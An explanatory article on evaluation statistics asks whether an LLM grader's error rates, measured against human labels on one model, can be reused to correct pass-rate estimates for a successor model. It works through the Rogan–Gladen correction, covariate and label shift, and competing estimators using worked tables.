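# When an automated grader's measured error rates can be reused on a successor AI model

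## How an automated grader is validated and why its error rates get reused

An automated grader, often called a judge in papers, is a program, usually a large language model, that reads another AI model's outputs and marks each one pass or fail. Developers rely on graders because much of what they want to measure has no answer key, such as whether a summary is faithful or a support agent solved the customer's problem, and reading thousands of outputs by hand takes too long. Graders make mistakes, so a careful lab checks its grader first. People label some hundreds of one model's outputs, and the lab calculates the grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those labels. When a newer model is released, the grader can mark all of the newer model's outputs in an afternoon, but no person has labelled any of them. People who work on evaluation disagree about whether the lab may use the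 old error rates to correct the new scores.

*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark of whether models admit to being AI when asked, for example, checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, against human labels. Two people each labelled 305 responses from five models as a disclosure, a claim to be human, or ambiguous, and they disagreed on 6.2% of them. The grader matched the human labels about as well as the two people matched each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.895 for the grader and 0.906 for the two people. That makes it a good grader by the usual standards, but the figures describe its performance on those five models.

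### One table and the rates in it

An output, X, is everything the grader is given: the task, the response, and any accompanying log of actions. Z is the human label, 1 if the output meets the human standard and 0 if it doesn't. V is the grader's verdict, 1 for pass and 0 for fail. The validation set consists of the outputs that have both a label and a verdict.

Suppose a lab has labelled 400 outputs from its current model, and the counts come out conveniently round:

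| | Grader passes (V = 1) | Grader fails (V = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly good (Z = 1)** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Truly bad (Z = 0)** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Total** | 220 | 180 | 400 |

The true pass rate, θ, is 200 out of 400, or 0.50. The judged pass rate, p, is 220 out of 400, or 0.55. So the grader overstates this model's pass rate by five percentage points.

Reading along the rows gives the grader's error rates. It passed 180 of the 200 good outputs, so its sensitivity, q1, is 0.90. It failed 160 of the 200 bad ones, so its specificity, q0, is 0.80. It passed the other 40 bad outputs, so its false-acceptance rate, 1 − q0, is 0.20. If "pass" means "safe to ship", those 40 are the more serious mistakes. The Youden index, J = q1 + q0 − 1, combines sensitivity and specificity into one number, here 0.70. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes good and bad outputs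 equally often, which makes its verdicts uninformative.

Reading down the columns gives the predictive values, which someone who has a verdict can use to judge how likely it is to be correct. Of the 220 outputs the grader passed, 180 are good, so the probability that a passed output is good is about 0.82. Of the 180 outputs it failed, 160 are bad, so the probability that a failed output is bad is about 0.89.

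Finally, the grader and the humans agree on 340 of the 400 outputs, or 0.85. Agreement is easy to misread because it averages sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the model's shares of good and bad outputs. A grader that passed every output could not tell good from bad, but it would agree with the humans 50% of the time on this model and 90% of the time on a model whose outputs were good nine times in ten.

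### From the judged pass rate back to the true one

The five-point gap between 0.55 and 0.50 follows from the error rates, and a little algebra removes it. Passes come from two places. Good outputs are a share θ of the total, and the grader passes a fraction q1 of them. Bad outputs are a share 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly passes a fraction 1 − q0 of those. Adding the two gives

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ).

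For the old model that is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, as the table has it. Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation into a straight line:

p = (q1 + q0 − 1)θ + (1 − q0).

With these error rates, the line runs from 0.20, for a model that never produces a good output, to 0.90, for a model that always does. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true pass rate of two thirds, so the grader overrates models below that rate and underrates models above it.

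Solving the line for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1).

With the old model's numbers, the formula gives (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposed this correction for language-model graders, with confidence intervals that account for the limited number of labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the correction the same way and compares it with other methods.

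The formula comes from disease screening and is much older than language models. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who are ill, and gave the formula to correct it. In grading, being ill corresponds to an output being truly good, and testing positive corresponds to the grader passing it.

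*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies the correction to HIV testing in an East African health survey. Of 225 pregnant participants, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. The test's error rates came from a separate, earlier study of pregnant people, in which it correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

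The error rates in that example came from one group of people and the test results from another. Edwards and colleagues say this requires the sensitivity and specificity to be "transportable" to the population under study. They also point out a partial check. If the error rates and the judged rate are an impossible combination, the correction returns a prevalence below 0 or above 1. If a new model scored 0.95 with the grader in the table, the formula would put its true pass rate at 1.07. Sampling noise can cause this in a small test, but in a large one it means the old error rates are wrong for the new model. A plausible result doesn't confirm the error rates, since a wrong pair will usually give one too.

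### Why labs reuse the numbers

The most obvious reason to reuse a grader's error rates is that new models come out so quickly. Google released four Gemini Flash models within 106 days in 2026, the last three weeks after its predecessor (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). New models can also appear in the middle of a research project. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) scored statistical code written by language models, using a grader checked against one author's assessments. They evaluated six models in August and had five newer ones to add by September.

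Human labelling is slower than automated grading and costs far more per output. As Lee and colleagues describe, labs therefore usually collect a fixed set of labels in advance, while new outputs keep arriving in batches. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which is fairly typical of practical advice, recommends calibrating a model-based grader closely against human experts and then, once the system is robust, using human review "only occasionally". It recommends frequent recalibration for research agents, whose work is harder to judge. The guide also says that teams with good evaluations can upgrade to a new model in days, and a fresh round of expert labelling for each upgrade would slow this down.

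There is also a less-discussed statistical reason to reuse error rates, which is that correcting the grader's verdicts may add no precision on the model that supplied the human labels. Suppose the lab in the table wants only the old model's true pass rate. Its 400 human labels alone give an estimate with a standard error of 2.5 points. The lab could instead use those labels to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, run the grader on an unlimited supply of further outputs, and apply the correction. By the variance formula in Lee and colleagues, the standard error would still be about 2.5 points. The table's numbers are invented, but they are not unusually pessimistic. When Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models' answers, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone, though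 they report an easier benchmark where one was. Chen and colleagues also prove that prediction-powered inference, another way of combining a few labels with many verdicts, gives a tighter estimate than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labels and verdicts come from the same model.

The correction is therefore useful mainly on the next model. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that prediction-powered methods generally need labels on the particular model under evaluation, while the Rogan–Gladen correction needs only q1 and q0. If those two values depend only on the grader, a lab can estimate them once and apply them to every model it tests. Four hundred labels could then serve five successors, or fifty. Fiedler calls this a practical shortcut that is justified only if the grader's error rates are the same across the models.

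Many people take a looser version of the shortcut without any formula. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), a benchmark of case-based business questions, the grader scored answers 6.4 percentage points more generously than human annotators on average, and the paper concludes that the grading suits tracking relative progress across "model generations". The thought must be that a steady leniency cancels when one subtracts one model's score from another's. But steady leniency is a stronger assumption than it looks. The grader in the table overrates a model with a true pass rate of 0.50 by five points and underrates one with a true pass rate of 0.80 by four, with exactly the same sensitivity and specificity both times. (The business benchmark uses percentage scores, not pass or fail, so the parallel is rough.)

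### A changed grader and a changed model

Two things can change between evaluations, and they need different checks. One is the grader, which a lab may replace with a newer version or its provider may update without notice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals, so any change in scores came from the grader. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and replacing version 3.1 with it changed 59% of the top-30% selection.

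A lab can check whether its grader has changed by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled outputs and having the current grader re-score them at intervals. Changes to the product can't affect the scores on these outputs, so if the scores change, the grader has changed. Yitao Li (2026) built an alarm on this principle in *Who Drifted*. In Li's main test, the alarm caught a silent version change in all 60 runs.

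The model under evaluation can also change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) points out that re-scoring the frozen set of old outputs can show that the grader is stable, but not that it is right about new outputs. The old outputs don't include whatever the successor does differently. From here on, we consider only changes to the model under evaluation, and the grader keeps the same weights, instructions and rubric.

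A grader's error rates can change from one model to the next even if the grader stays the same, because sensitivity is an average over the good outputs that a particular model wrote. Suppose the grader passes 95% of good answers when they are short and 70% when they are long. If four fifths of the old model's good answers were short, the grader's sensitivity is 0.90, the figure in the table. If four fifths of the successor's good answers are long, its sensitivity is 0.75. Whether real successors differ from their predecessors in ways that matter to real graders, and how large the effect is, are empirical questions.

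Official guidance leaves open whether a grader's error rates measured on one model can be reused on its successor. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to use the same graders for every model to keep results comparable. Both recommendations are sensible, but a sample that represents the old model's outputs may not represent the new one's, and using the same grader makes the comparison fair only if it errs in the same way on both models.

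Once the grader has marked the successor's outputs, the lab knows only the new model's judged pass rate. The true pass rate, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and agreement all require human labels that don't exist yet. Some of the numbers in the old table would carry over to the new model under covariate shift, label shift or conditional-error invariance, but which ones depends on which of these assumptions holds, if any.

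## Covariate shift, label shift and conditional-error invariance compared

Without labels on the successor's outputs, a lab can reach the successor's true pass rate only by assuming that some probability is the same for both models. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call the general problem impossible without an assumption of this kind. If P_old stands for probabilities over the old model's outputs and P_new for probabilities over the successor's, the three candidates are:

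- Covariate shift: P_new(Z = 1 | X = x) = P_old(Z = 1 | X = x) for every output x. People would be equally likely to pass a given output whichever model wrote it.
- Label shift: P_new(X = x | Z = z) = P_old(X = x | Z = z) for every output x, and for z = 0 and z = 1. The successor's good outputs are like a fresh sample of the old model's good outputs, its bad outputs are like a fresh sample of the old bad ones, and only the proportions differ.
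- Conditional-error invariance: P_new(V = 1 | Z = z) = P_old(V = 1 | Z = z) for z = 0 and z = 1. The grader has the same sensitivity q1 and the same specificity q0 on both models.

Covariate shift and label shift are named for what changes, but they are useful because of what stays fixed. In statistics, covariates are the inputs to a prediction, which here are the outputs under evaluation.

### Covariate shift

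If the human standard is a fixed rule, an output's content alone determines whether it is good. Lee and colleagues make this assumption by using a function that maps each output to 1 or 0. P(Z = 1 | X = x) is then 1 for every good output and 0 for every bad one, whichever model produced it, so covariate shift holds between any two models. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, lists this as a special case of the definition. Because covariate shift is so easy to satisfy here, assuming it may not support strong conclusions.

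*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats deterministic labelling, in which a fixed rule sets each label, as an oversimplification because it leaves out label noise and hidden factors that influence the label. Noise alone doesn't violate the covariate shift assumption if the same kind of people label both models' outputs, because an ambiguous response then has the same chance of a pass whichever model wrote it. Hidden factors can violate it. Suppose the grader reads only a support agent's final message, while the human labellers check whether the refund went through. Two models can both write "I have issued your refund", but if one of them writes it falsely more often, the same X has a different chance of being good for each model, and the assumption fails. It also fails if the labellers' standard changes, which statisticians call concept shift. *Binary Quantification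 and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental comparison of methods for estimating class shares, calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift and reports no such method designed to counter it. The likely remedy is to collect new labels.

Even when covariate shift holds perfectly, the grader's error rates can change. The sensitivity is an average over good outputs:

q1 = Σ P(V = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x | Z = 1), summed over all outputs x.

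A fixed grader keeps the first factor the same, but covariate shift does not restrict the second, the mix of good outputs that a particular model writes. This is why the sensitivity fell in the earlier example of short and long answers, even though the human rule and the grader's treatment of each answer stayed the same.

What a lab can do under covariate shift is reweight its old labels. Lipton and colleagues trace the idea to Shimodaira, who proposed in 2000 that one should correct a model by weighting each training example by the ratio of its probability in the new data to its probability in the old. Applied to pass rates, the identity is

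θ_new = the average of w(X) · Z over the old labelled outputs, where w(x) = P_new(X = x) / P_old(X = x).

Suppose the two models' outputs differ only in length, with four fifths of the old model's outputs short and four fifths of the successor's long. Each labelled short output then gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each labelled long one a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. These weights don't depend on the grader's verdicts. If the lab has 400 labels, 80 of them on long outputs, those 80 carry four fifths of the total weight, and the 400 labels give only about as much precision as 123 unweighted ones.

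The weights exist only where the old and new outputs overlap. If the successor solves a problem by a method the old model never used, the human rule still covers its answer, so covariate shift holds, but there are no old labels for answers of that kind. Tasche shows formally that one cannot learn the labelling rule from old data where the old distribution puts no probability, even though the rule is the same. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a version of their method for covariate shift that requires overlap and known weights. They demonstrated it on census data with age and sex as inputs, having sampled women and men themselves with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With text, w(x) would be the ratio of the two models' probabilities of writing exactly the answer x. A lab has to replace the text with a few measured features, such as length, and hope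 that covariate shift still holds for them.

### Label shift

In the standard illustration of label shift, Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays from a population in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. Since the detector hasn't changed, the patient population must have. If the cause is an outbreak, this is label shift, because pneumonia is more common but looks the same on an X-ray as before. The covariate shift assumption can fail in the same outbreak. If the only recorded symptom is a cough, the outbreak raises the chance that a coughing patient has pneumonia without raising the chance that a pneumonia patient coughs.

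Label shift implies conditional-error invariance, as Lipton and colleagues prove in their first lemma. In the sum for q1 above, P(V = 1 | X = x) is the same for both models because the grader is the same, and P(X = x | Z = 1) is the same by label shift, so q1 is the same. Replacing Z = 1 with Z = 0 gives the result for q0.

The proof requires that the verdict depend on the label only through the output. A grader that is also told which model wrote each output seems to violate this requirement. Counting the model's name as part of X repairs the proof, but then label shift fails, because none of the old model's good outputs carried the new model's name.

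Angelopoulos and colleagues give a real example in which the label-shift assumption worked. An underwater instrument at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution photographs organic particles, and a neural network sorts the images into plankton and detritus. The researchers measured the network's errors on 421,238 labelled images from 2013 and used them to estimate how much plankton there was among 329,832 images from 2014. The main difference between the years was how common plankton was. The corrected interval contained the count from hand labelling, while the network's raw count was wrong. Plankton in 2014 presumably looked much like plankton in 2013. For the assumption to hold for a successor model, its good answers would have to resemble its predecessor's in length, format, vocabulary and method, which seems unlikely if a company has retrained the model to behave differently.

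Lipton and colleagues also use a causal rule of thumb from Schölkopf and co-workers. Covariate shift suits cases where the inputs cause the label, and label shift suits cases where the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In grading, people read the output and then decide on the label, so the rule favours covariate shift, though it does not exclude label shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that both can hold at once when the label is deterministic, and that methods based on label shift are then often easier to use because they work with a handful of labels rather than high-dimensional inputs. But the causal order gives a lab no reason to expect label shift between two language models.

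The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't need label shift. It needs only conditional-error invariance, which label shift implies but which can also hold without it. Suppose the successor puts every answer in bullet points, which the old model never did, but its good and bad answers are otherwise like the old model's. Suppose also that the human standard concerns only correctness, and that the grader gives the same verdict with or without bullets. Label shift is then false, because none of the successor's good answers could have come from the old model. Yet the grader still passes 90% of the good answers and fails 80% of the bad ones, so the old error rates are exactly right. Invariance can even hold by luck, if the grader has become harsher on some good outputs and more lenient on others in amounts that cancel.

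Label shift is the stronger assumption, but a lab can test it without any new labels. Lipton and colleagues propose estimating the new pass rate, reweighting the old labelled outputs to match it, and checking whether the reweighted collection looks like the new outputs. If the pass rate were 0.50 for the old model and an estimated 0.80 for the successor, each old good output would count 0.80/0.50 = 1.6 times and each old bad one 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 times. The bulleted successor would fail this test, even though the correction would be accurate for it. So a failed test refutes label shift but leaves open whether the old error rates still apply.

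### Why error rates and predictive values cannot both carry over

Now take a successor that is better than the old model, with a true pass rate of 0.80, and suppose that conditional-error invariance holds exactly. The grader's sensitivity is still 0.90 and its specificity is still 0.80. In 400 of the successor's outputs one would expect these counts:

| | Grader passes (V = 1) | Grader fails (V = 0) | Total |
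|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly good (Z = 1)** | 288 | 32 | 320 |
| **Truly bad (Z = 0)** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 304 | 96 | 400 |

The judged pass rate is 304 out of 400, or 0.76. Both predictive values have changed a lot since the old model. The probability that a passed output is good has risen from 0.82 to 288/304, or 0.95, and the probability that a failed output is bad has fallen from 0.89 to 64/96, or 0.67.

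This has to happen. Among passed outputs, the good ones are a share θq1 of the total and the bad ones a share (1 − θ)(1 − q0). Dividing one by the other gives Bayes' rule in the form of odds:

P(Z = 1 | V = 1) / P(Z = 0 | V = 1) = [q1 / (1 − q0)] × [θ / (1 − θ)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the ratio of good to bad outputs among those the grader passed. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which depends only on the grader's error rates, and the second is the prior odds, which depends only on the pass rate. For this grader the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. The old model's prior odds were 1, so its posterior odds were 4.5. The successor's prior odds are 4, so its posterior odds are 18. If the error rates stay fixed and the pass rate changes, the posterior odds must change. If the predictive values stay fixed and the pass rate changes, the likelihood ratio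 must change, so at least one error rate must change too.

The exceptions are graders that never make one kind of mistake. If q0 = 1, the grader accepts no bad outputs, the likelihood ratio is infinite, and a passed output is certainly good at any pass rate. A formal proof checker comes close to this, since it should not accept a wrong proof, though it may reject a correct one written in a form it cannot read. For failed outputs the likelihood ratio is (1 − q1)/q0, which is zero only if q1 = 1. So if the pass rate changes while the error rates stay the same, a grader that is better than chance keeps both of its predictive values only if it is perfect.

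To relate the assumptions about outputs to the numbers in the grader's table, suppose we keep only the verdict on each output, so that X is just "pass" or "fail". Label shift for this reduced X is conditional-error invariance. Covariate shift for the reduced X means that the predictive values are fixed, so a passed output has the same chance of being good as before, and so does a failed one. Tasche proves that the two kinds of shift behave differently under such a reduction. If label shift holds for the full output, it always holds for the verdict too, which restates the lemma of Lipton and colleagues. Covariate shift carries over to the verdict for every possible overlapping successor only if the verdict is "sufficient", meaning that once one knows the verdict, the full output gives no more information about the label.

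This requirement is severe if the human standard is a fixed rule. The full output then determines the label, so the verdict would have to determine it too, which happens only if the grader is always right or always wrong. Covariate shift for the full output, which a lab gets almost automatically, therefore doesn't generally justify reusing predictive values. Tasche also gives an example in which each case has a numerical score, the scores in each class follow a bell-shaped distribution, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Covariate shift holds for the score, but reusing the predictive values fails to recover the true rate.

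Medical statisticians have long disagreed about which half of the table to treat as stable. The usual approach, called the sampling paradigm, takes the distribution of symptoms for a given disease as fundamental. Sensitivity and specificity are quantities of this type. In 1976 the statistician Dawid argued for a diagnostic paradigm, which starts from the probability of a disease given the symptoms. He thought the prevailing emphasis was largely inappropriate, and pointed out that under reasonable conditions these diagnostic probabilities need no correction for selection bias. For example, if patients reach a hospital because of their symptoms, the mix of symptoms there will be unusual, but a patient with given symptoms can be as likely to have the disease as anyone else with them. Dawid's argument is consistent with the algebra above. It concerns which quantity selection leaves unchanged,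 and in grading that depends on how the successor differs from the old model.

### Five estimates of the successor's pass rate

The choice matters because the common ways of estimating a pass rate each rely on a different quantity staying fixed. One of the most popular is the difference estimator, the basic form of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues designed it for a small labelled sample and a large unlabelled sample from the same source. It takes the judged pass rate on the large sample and subtracts the grader's average overstatement, measured on the labelled one:

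estimate = p_unlabelled − (p_labelled − θ_labelled).

When both samples come from the same model, this estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, though a bad grader makes it noisy. With the old model's 400 labels and an unlimited supply of verdicts on further old outputs, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, against 2.5 for the labels alone. Matching that precision with labels alone would take about 680 of them. In one application tested by Angelopoulos and colleagues, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images instead of 449.

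It goes wrong if the lab takes the unlabelled outputs from the successor and the labels from the old model. On the old model the grader overstated the pass rate by five points, 0.55 against 0.50, so the estimate for the successor is 0.76 − 0.05 = 0.71. But the grader understates the successor's pass rate by four points, and the lab has adjusted in the wrong direction. Under conditional-error invariance, a little algebra turns the estimator into

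J · θ_new + (1 − J) · θ_old,

a weighted average of the two models' true pass rates. With J = 0.70, it picks up only 70% of any improvement. The estimate also looks deceptively precise. Its nominal 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.75 and excludes the true value. This isn't a defect in the method as published, since Angelopoulos and colleagues state the same-source assumption and give a separate version for label shift. That version inverts the matrix of the grader's error rates, and with two labels the point estimate is the Rogan–Gladen correction under another name.

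Lee and colleagues compare five estimators and match each to the probability that has to be equal on the labelled and unlabelled outputs. In the terms used here, and with the running example added, the comparison looks like this:

| Estimator | How to compute it for the successor | What has to hold | Result (truth 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged pass rate | p_new | Judged and true pass rates are equal on the successor | 0.76 |
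| Old labels only | θ_old | Same true pass rate on both models | 0.50 |
| Difference estimator | p_new − (p_old − θ_old) | Same gap between verdicts and labels | 0.71 |
| Reused predictive values | p_new × 0.82 + (1 − p_new) × 0.11 | Same predictive values | 0.65 |
| Rogan–Gladen | (p_new + q0 − 1) / (q1 + q0 − 1) | Same sensitivity and specificity | 0.80 |

The 0.82 and 0.11 are the old model's shares of good outputs among those the grader passed and failed. If they are reused, the estimate captures only about half of the real improvement from 0.50 to 0.65. Both this estimator and the difference estimator assume an invariance that doesn't hold here, and both do worse than the uncorrected judged rate, which is off by four points.

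Lee and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation. They gave a grader a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, fixed the true pass rate of the new outputs at 0.5, and varied the pass rate of the labelled outputs from 0.25 to 0.75. They averaged 10,000 runs per setting, each with 1,000 new outputs and 200 labelled ones. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across the whole range, while the three other estimates that use old labels were biased whenever the two pass rates differed. Putting these settings into the formulas shows that, when the labelled pass rate is 0.25, old labels alone give an estimate about 25 points too low, reused predictive values about 18 too low, and the difference estimator about 10 too low. When the labelled pass rate is 0.75, the same three estimates are about 25, 16 and 10 points too high. The raw judged rate is about 10 points too high throughout.

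The simulation shows what follows from conditional-error invariance, but not whether real graders have the property, because the simulated grader was given the same error rates on both sets. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that evaluators use the same grader and prompt on both sets. That only guarantees that the grader treats the same output the same way, which keeps P(V | X) fixed, whereas the error rates are P(V | Z). Inferring that the error rates also stay fixed requires something like label shift, or a grader that ignores whatever has changed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that length, style or prompt type could affect the grader differently across datasets.

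Even with the right assumption, a lab has to include the uncertainty in the old error rates in its estimate for the successor. With 200 good and 200 bad labelled outputs, and unlimited grader verdicts on the successor, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 0.80 has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, for a 95% interval of about 0.75 to 0.85. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (Si, Park and colleagues, 2023) addresses the related problem of giving each case a set of possible labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one, and shows that the guarantee depends on accounting for the error in the estimated rates. The old validation set must also contain enough good and bad outputs, because if the old model almost never failed, the lab has very few bad outputs from which to estimate specificity.

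Many evaluation reports give a single accuracy figure for the grader, which doesn't carry over to the successor even in this favourable case. In the running example, agreement with people rises from 85% on the old outputs to (288 + 64)/400, or 88%, on the successor's, although neither error rate changes. A lab also can't recover the two error rates from the agreement figure. If it knew only the 85% and assumed that the grader was equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it would correct 0.76 to 0.87, which is seven points too high.

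### When the predictive values are the stable quantity

If the predictive values stayed fixed instead, reusing them would give the right answer and the Rogan–Gladen correction would not. Suppose the "successor" is the old model with a filter that runs the same grader on every output and randomly discards 110 of every 180 that fail. Of the 400 outputs in the original table, the 220 that passed and 70 that failed remain, so the judged pass rate is 220/290, or 0.76, the same as before. Because the filter uses only the verdicts, passed and failed outputs are each as likely to be good as they were before filtering. About 188 of the 290 outputs are good, so the true pass rate is 0.65. Reusing the predictive values gives this rate, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.80, which is 15 points too high. Although the grader itself is unchanged, its sensitivity on these outputs has risen to 0.96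 and its specificity has fallen to 0.61.

This is selection on the symptom, where Dawid's diagnostic probabilities need no correction. Selection on the label instead preserves the error rates but changes the predictive values. For example, if a lab collects equal numbers of good and bad outputs for its validation set, as Lipton and colleagues recommend when one can choose the examples, the predictive values depend on that chosen balance. Neither kind of selection describes a real successor, because its developers have changed both how it writes and how often it is right. Some developers may also have trained their model on outputs that a similar grader approved.

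A judged pass rate of 0.76 corresponds to a true pass rate of 0.80 if the grader's error rates are stable, or 0.65 if its predictive values are. Both estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the earlier check for impossible values rules out neither, and collecting more verdicts would only measure the 0.76 more precisely. To choose between them, a lab needs either labels on the successor's outputs or a reason to believe that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates whichever model it grades.

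## The case for treating error rates as a property of the grader

The simplest reason to expect stable error rates is that the grader hasn't changed. On this view, sensitivity and specificity are properties of the grader, much as a kitchen scale that reads 2% heavy will do so no matter whose flour it weighs. A lab could then apply the old error rates to any successor without collecting new labels. We call this plain reuse.

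### The argument for plain reuse

Lee and colleagues give the fullest version of the argument. They treat a set of verdicts as depending on the share of good outputs, which differs between models, and on how the grader behaves given the true label. They assume the grader's behaviour stays fixed because the same grader and prompt are used throughout, and they call this a "mild and realistic assumption".

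Treating error rates as a property of the grader is appealing partly because the alternatives look worse. Developers usually release a successor because it is better, and the other estimators that use old labels generally go wrong when the pass rate changes. If something has to carry over, the error rates are the natural candidate, since neither rate changes just because the successor has more good outputs. But whatever improved the model may also have changed what its good and bad outputs look like, which could change the error rates.

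Fiedler calls this approach "judge-centric" calibration. The lab uses the labelled outputs to test the grader, on the assumption that it matters little who wrote them. Fiedler is sceptical of that assumption, which is the source of the saving in labels described earlier. The lab can also test a new grader on the old labelled outputs.

A group at Meta relies on the same assumption when choosing between graders. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the straight line that connects judged and true pass rates. If two models have true pass rates that differ by Δθ, and the grader has the same error rates on both, their judged pass rates differ by

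Δp = J · Δθ.

The grader shrinks every real difference between models by the same factor, its Youden index (J). So they recommend choosing the grader with the highest J, which is also the one with the highest average of sensitivity and specificity (balanced accuracy). In one example, 8.3% of responses violate a safety rule. Grader A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the safe responses, while grader B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher overall accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because most responses are safe. But A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, so a ten-point difference between two models' violation rates would appear as about six points under A and five under B.

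If the assumption holds, plain reuse looks best for comparing models. Any grader with J above zero will rank models correctly, given enough outputs, even if its error rates are unknown. To recover the size of a difference, one divides by J, and Fiedler shows that the specificity otherwise cancels out. Suppose the judged pass rates for two successors, using the grader in the running example, are 0.76 and 0.73. The corrected difference is 0.03/0.70, or 4.3 points, and the uncertainty in the old error rates adds only about 0.2 points to its standard error. However, dividing by a positive J can widen a difference but never reverse it, so if the verdicts put the wrong model ahead, the correction will increase its lead.

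Collot and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that error rates are stable across the models being compared. They note that some graders favour outputs from themselves or related models, and call detecting this an "essential but orthogonal challenge". They also advise building the validation set from several models' responses to capture model-specific biases. This advice is sensible but is in tension with the assumption, because one model's responses would be enough if errors depended only on the grader. Mixing several models' responses gives the grader's average error rates across those models, which may or may not be close to its error rates on the successor.

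### Does being correct cause an answer's features?

Label shift would guarantee stable error rates. The causal rule of thumb mentioned earlier would favour label shift if grading resembled diagnosis, where one predicts a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) call such problems anticausal in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*.

The argument depends on a general principle stated in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), that the separate parts of a causal process do not inform or influence each other. How common a disease is and how it produces symptoms are two such parts, so an outbreak can make the disease more common without changing how it produces symptoms. If correctness produces an answer's features in the same way, a better model can give more correct answers that look the same as before.

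We can test the direction of cause by changing one thing and seeing whether the other changes. If we change the last digit of a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem so that it is right, the correct label changes too. But if a supervisor overrules a labeller and changes the label from fail to pass, the answer stays the same. So the answer's features cause it to be correct, not the other way round.

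A defender can reply that an answer's text and its correctness share a hidden cause, which is whether the model worked out the problem. A model that did will write a coherent derivation and reach the right result, while one that is guessing will write something vaguer and usually be wrong. Working out the problem then plays the role of the disease. This seems a fair description of many answers, but it doesn't give label shift, because the language model turns the solution into text, and the developer has replaced that model. A flu outbreak doesn't change how flu causes symptoms, but a successor may write out a correct solution in half the words, or write a more fluent guess when it has no solution.

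The assumptions in the causal literature already exclude this situation. Schölkopf and colleagues consider the simplest setting, with one cause, one effect and no unobserved confounder, meaning no hidden factor that influences both. In grading, the model's identity influences both how often answers are correct and how they are written. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) covers a case in which some features cause the label and others result from it. Covariate shift holds there only if the change of setting does not directly affect the features that result from the label. Label shift similarly requires that the change of setting affect features only by changing the label. But a change of model directly affects length, format and phrasing, whatever the label.

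The 2012 paper reanalyses results from three earlier studies to see when unlabelled data help a learning algorithm. It doesn't measure whether a classifier's error rates stay the same when the source of its inputs changes.

The remaining argument is narrower and is about where the grader's mistakes come from. Suppose a grader only compares the final number in an answer with a reference solution, and occasionally misreads a digit at random. Its mistakes don't depend on how the rest of the answer is written, so its error rates would be a property of the grader. We would need evidence that the same is true of a grader that reads the reasoning and makes an overall judgment.

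### What the supporting experiments test

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They paired responses from six models, including GPT-4, Claude-v1 and Vicuna-13B, with those of randomly chosen opponents. They then estimated each model's win rate among human voters, using GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. For each model, they randomly assigned 10% of the comparisons to a validation set and treated the other 90% as if they had no human votes. They measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity on the 10%, corrected its verdicts on the 90%, and repeated the procedure 100 times.

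The grader's raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, depending on the model, and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Three other graders showed the same trend. The raw verdicts sometimes ranked the models in the wrong order, and the correction helped restore the right one.

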